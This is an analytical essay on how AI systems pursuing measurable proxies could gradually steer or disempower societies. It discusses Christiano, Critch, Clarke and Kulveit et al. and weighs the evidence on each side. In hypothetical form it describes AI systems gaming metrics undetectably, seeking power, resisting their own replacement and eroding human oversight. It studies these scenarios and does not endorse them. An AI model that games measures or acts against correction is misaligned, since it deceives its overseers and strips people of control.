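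For now, the usual response to a test that is no longer useful is to replace it, which is a fast version of the proxy treadmill. OpenAI supported SWE-bench Verified for 18 months and SWE-bench Pro for five. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with harder tasks and more private questions soon after Astra's launch, and ARC Prize is already considering what its next test should measure. Quick replacement leaves less time for questions to leak, but also for people to find faults. SWE-bench Pro became the recommended test before anyone noticed that nearly a third of its tasks were broken.

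## Long-run forecasts: societies steered by what can be measured

When a benchmark stops being useful, AI companies can switch to another one. In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued that whole societies could lose the ability to replace bad measures. He was describing what might happen if nobody solves "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. His best guess was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

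The part of his forecast that concerns measurement comes down to five premises:

1. It is easier to pursue a goal that people can measure quickly than one they cannot.
2. Machine learning widens this gap.
3. Competing institutions therefore hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want.
4. The stand-ins drift away from what people want, and the drift eventually becomes too complicated for people to correct.
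5. By then, people can no longer take back the influence they have given away.

If all five hold, easily measured targets will shape the long-term future more than anyone's intentions. Companies would make more of their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces would make people feel safer by suppressing complaints. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

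### Why machine learning might favour measurable goals

Christiano's main example of the gap between goals that are easy and hard to measure is an election. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because the results take years to appear and Bob never sees what would have happened if Alice had lost. Much of machine learning works by trying many things and doing more of whatever succeeds, so it needs results soon enough to learn from them.

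The cases from science and medicine support the first premise well. Hiring committees counted papers and drug companies counted extra heartbeats because both counts gave quick results. Neither case involved machine learning, however, and in a comment on Christiano's essay, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make the problem worse. He argued that a system with general intelligence should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. If so, the bias towards measurable goals is a limitation of current methods and could disappear as they improve.

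Christiano agreed that AI need not have this bias. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, and he added that overcoming the bias would, in a sense, require solving alignment. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote a much longer version of the forecast, suggested another reason for hope. What people value might be a complicated combination of measurable things, which a good enough proxy could capture. He did not claim to know whether this was true, and he warned that such a proxy might still fail as systems became more powerful.

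Companies now train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, which lets the models follow requests that nobody could write down as a formula. This supports Baumann. But a judgement made in a few seconds is also a quick measure. In the *Moloch's Bargain* experiments, training a model on an audience's approval usually made its text less honest.

The evidence from AI's performance on different kinds of work is also mixed. Models have solved long-standing mathematical problems but still fail most of the freelance jobs in the Center for AI Safety's test, as one would expect if machine learning favoured tasks with checkable results. However, they are improving quickly at the freelance jobs too. To show that the gap between easily checked work and other work is widening, researchers would have to compare progress on tasks that are equally difficult for people but differ in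 how quickly anyone can check the result.

### Competition without a culprit

The third premise requires institutions to keep handing over decisions even when some of the people in charge have doubts. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives the example of American police departments that use software to predict crime. The software can be biased against people of colour, but it is cheaper than hiring more staff. A police chief who gave it up might see reported crime rise and lose a promotion. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this may not be a failure, because if the software reduces crime, people might reasonably prefer it to human officers who are also biased.

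Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, proposed a general account of pressures like these. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may even be easier than persuading one person to leave it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, explains that one should look less at what particular companies do than at roles and the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions.

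Critch illustrates the danger with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that manages staff better than human managers do, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, until they can mine, build and generate power without human help. They sell people cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone is harmed. By the time people agree there is a problem, they depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies keep expanding and use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

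In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules loosen them because their economies are falling behind. All the versions end the same way. This goes further than accidental steering, in which several parties cause a failure that none of them foresaw, because here correcting any one party would not change the outcome. But Critch wrote the endings himself, so the stories illustrate what a robust process would look like without showing that this one is robust.

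The story is also puzzling if each company's AI serves its owners well. The owners need air and water too, so a faithful system would warn them of the danger. A few powerful governments have authority over most of the largest AI companies and could force them to slow down. On this view, the catastrophe happens only if AI systems fail their own users, and the best protection is to build systems that don't. The reply is that consulting people takes time. A board might tell its AI to stop asking for approval because rivals have stopped, even if every board would prefer that they all kept asking.

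The strength of that reply depends on how much growth a company gives up by looking after people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ruthless companies reinvest 99% of their income, while considerate ones reinvest 95% and spend more on people. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the considerate companies will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the ruthless ones have grown 10,000-fold, so they will be far from extinct. But if waiting for human approval halves a company's growth rate, that company will have grown only 100-fold in the same time and will be a hundredth of its rivals' size. Critch's story therefore depends much more on human oversight being slow than on people being expensive to support.

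Competition does not always work this way. Critch points out that some robust processes protect people, and he supports a proposal to have companies compete to supply regulation that keeps up with AI. He thinks making individual AI systems care about human survival would help, but that societies would also need to reduce competitive pressure.

### Whether people could still correct the measures

People have often noticed bad measures and replaced them. Clarke describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Officers' careers came to depend on its figures, and they responded by recording fewer crimes or downgrading them to less serious ones. According to a podcast Clarke cites, New York's reported crime was down by 80% one year, but officers interviewed about it put the real fall at about 40%. If the police had originally recorded every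 crime, these figures would mean they were now recording only one in three. The manipulation came to light, however, and the city may still have been safer than before.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's essay, expected people to catch AI systems in much the same way. A system told to reduce crime might make the crime report form longer so fewer people completed it. People would soon notice and forbid the trick. Each scandal would also make the public more cautious about the next system, so Hobson thought the result would probably be no worse than modern capitalism.

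Forbidding tricks has a drawback, which Hobson partly acknowledged. Suppose a system could find 100 ways to make crime look lower than it is, and investigators can detect 90 of them. Once those 90 are forbidden, any trick still in use is one the investigators cannot detect. The outcome depends on whether the other ten are easier than preventing crime. If they are harder, the system has a stronger incentive to prevent crime, and the investigators will have succeeded without finding every trick.

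People may also get better at investigating. Shah thought the problem would probably resolve itself because AI could improve human reasoning as well as compete with it. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a half-failed world could last. He expected people with reasonably trustworthy AI to use it to build better systems and undo existing harms, such as websites that manipulate users into clicking. If they had lost the power to do that, he thought they would eventually lose nearly all control over the future.

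Christiano answers that fixing proxies would itself become too complicated for people, so they would have to give that job to AI systems too. Those systems would also learn by trial and error and need a measurable target of their own. This is a serious difficulty where people can't check the advice. A mathematician can use a proof from an untrustworthy source by checking each step, but few people could check an AI's claim that a new tax system would leave the country better off in fifty years.

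It is also unclear how easily people could investigate an AI system they suspected. Clarke worried that machine-learning systems are harder to understand than human institutions. Shah answered that researchers can inspect an AI model more thoroughly than a human brain, so replacing individual workers with AI might make organisations easier to understand. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but it is hard to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post. The answer may depend on whether AI replaces people one at a time or takes over an entire institution.

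### How the drift could become permanent

Even a serious mistake is not permanent if people can correct it later. Christiano said little in his essay about what would stop them, so Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could, each with a historical precedent.

| Mechanism | Why people might not remove harmful AI systems | Clarke's precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Whoever gives them up first falls behind | Māori tribes without guns were devastated by tribes that had bought them from the British |
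| Regulatory capture | People who profit from them resist new rules | Five oil companies had spent €251 million lobbying the European Union since 2010 |
| Genuine ambiguity | Measured results look good, so people disagree about whether there is a problem | Scientists did not reach a consensus on human-caused climate change until the 1990s |
| Dependency | People have lost the skills to manage without them | Farming communities grew too large to go back to hunting and gathering |
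| Opposition | The systems act to prevent changes | British settlers in New Zealand turned to confiscation and war |

Clarke considers New Zealand a fairly close analogy. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and early trade with the British made them better off. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for the equivalent of about NZ$225,000 today. By 1872 the British had a large share of control over the country's future. Each tribe had good reasons to trade, but the Māori as a whole lost much of their land.

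The precedents are less helpful than they look. The British wanted land and had an army, so New Zealand shows how a group can lose control to rivals seeking power, but it does not show that the same could happen with AI systems that merely pursue bad measures. Climate change is hard to reverse for physical reasons, as Clarke notes, and scholars dispute whether farming made life worse.

Clarke also chose cases where the change lasted, and he recommends looking for others where it did not. In one of his cases, the ozone layer, governments agreed from 1987 to cut and later phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, although companies were making money from them. Agreement was easier because substitutes were available, and an AI system that did the same work without the harm might help in a similar way.

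Dependence on AI would not by itself make bad measures permanent. People who depended on AI could still improve it unless something stopped them, just as a country that depends on electricity can replace a dirty power station with a clean one. Collective action problems, lobbying and ambiguity could delay the improvement for decades, but people can eventually overcome them. Some critics conclude that bad measures become a permanent catastrophe only if AI systems also seek power and use it to prevent people from changing them.

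Christiano has largely accepted this. In a later clarification, he described the catastrophic versions of his scenario as a kind of "misaligned power-seeking" and called this the main way the problem would become permanent. The second part of his original essay explains how power-seeking systems might arise. Training selects whatever scores well, and a system that sought influence would have a reason to score well, because people would then give it more responsibility. The fifth premise therefore depends on a further conjecture about what training produces. Christiano also conceded to Shulman that his essay was misleading about the pace of events, because an outside observer might find the period of slow drift quite brief.

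A system's ability to resist change would depend on its scope. Clarke imagines an AI police service that has until the end of each day to minimise complaints. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would have no reason to plan a long campaign against reform. A more general system with long-term goals might cut funding for research on its replacement or set its opponents against one another. Clarke's early example of AI changing people to suit its targets is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that recommendation algorithms make users more extreme because extreme users are more predictable. The Facebook and Instagram experiments give this claim little support, since three months without the ranking algorithm did not detectably change participants' political views.

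Clarke also found it unclear how bad the permanent outcome would be. People might slowly die out, or live in comfort with no real freedom. If earlier corrections had left the AI systems with good enough proxies, people might even live better than they do today and lose only the chance of something better still.

### When institutions no longer need people

Another account of permanence does not require any AI system to seek power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Voting and boycotts also help, but they work better when people can withhold something that others need. If AI could do nearly everything people do, people would lose that leverage.

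Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore pay people to make things that people want to buy. If AI replaced most workers, their wages would go to the owners of AI systems or perhaps, in effect, to the systems themselves. Ordinary people might then be outbid for land that could either grow food or hold a data centre.

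Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI companies to today's "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil or similar revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. They make a similar argument about culture. Ideas that ruin the communities holding them have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea even if it were disastrous for people.

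This is a cause of drift that the earlier cases lack. A company's profit depends on pleasing whoever has money to spend. If most of that money no longer belongs to people, profit becomes a worse guide to human welfare, even when every company advertises honestly and every customer is well informed. Companies that failed people could then stay profitable, and so survive, by serving their other customers well.

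Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people are richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the absolute case, they struggle to get food and shelter while the economy booms.

People could keep an income without working if they owned shares in AI companies or if governments taxed those companies and shared out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution shifts the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. They add that ownership may not last either, citing the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country before the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to industrialists.

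Retired people keep their political influence although they do little paid work, and democracies spend heavily on their pensions. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues since the 1970s. Both examples suggest that laws and voting habits can outlast the economic conditions that helped to create them. But retired people live in societies where younger people still do the work and staff the army, and Norway also taxes its citizens heavily. There is no example yet of a society where hardly anyone's labour is needed.

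Two later papers approach the forecast differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as an unintended risk involving many agents and no single decisive event. In the pathway it models, AI displaces workers, who then cannot afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI has been developed, from managing its spread through society and meeting people's needs. The paper takes the scenario as given and considers where to intervene, without testing whether the scenario is likely.

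*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more critical. It points out that the account by Kulveit and colleagues shares an assumption with one by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until some shock causes a collapse. Both assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption matters because people's losses could interrupt the advance. Mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI while they still had the power to do so, or leave AI companies with too few paying customers to fund further research. The account by Kulveit and colleagues requires progress to continue until AI can outcompete people at almost everything, though it does not require a sudden leap in ability.

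Some hope that voters would step in, but they argue that companies would first use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The tobacco industry did this for decades, but many governments eventually restricted smoking, so a rich industry can still lose.

### What would count against the forecast

Estimates of the danger vary widely. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Christiano thought people would probably avoid catastrophe. These are personal judgements, and it is more useful to ask what could disprove each part of the argument.

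| Claim | Support from observed systems | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable goals are easier to pursue | Strong, from science, medicine and markets | Institutions routinely rewarding slow, hard-to-judge results as effectively as quick ones |
| Machine learning widens the gap | Mixed | AI improving just as fast at tasks whose results take years to judge |
| Competition makes institutions hand over control | Good evidence of competitive pressure, little yet about giving up control to AI | Companies and countries with close human oversight keeping pace with the rest |
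| People become unable to correct bad measures | Conjecture, though some failures have lasted decades | Investigators using AI to expose manipulation faster than new forms appear |
| The loss of influence becomes permanent | Conjecture | Societies that depend heavily on AI repeatedly replacing harmful systems |
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Suggestive, from rentier states | People keeping their political power after most paid work has disappeared |

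Rising wages would be weak evidence that workers will continue to do well. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks and then collapse shortly before AI can do all of them. National income could keep growing throughout.

The forecast could become impossible to refute if good figures can always be dismissed as the work of systems that manipulate figures. Researchers can avoid this by checking the figures with a method that the suspected system does not control. Criminologists already do this by asking a random sample of people whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they never reported. If recorded crime fell by 80% and the survey showed a similar fall, that would be good evidence that the police had not simply stopped recording crimes.

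Kulveit and colleagues propose several new measures of human influence, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and AI's share of national income. These would be informative at first. But if a government started fining companies whose AI made too many decisions, a company could comply by paying someone to approve each decision without reading it.
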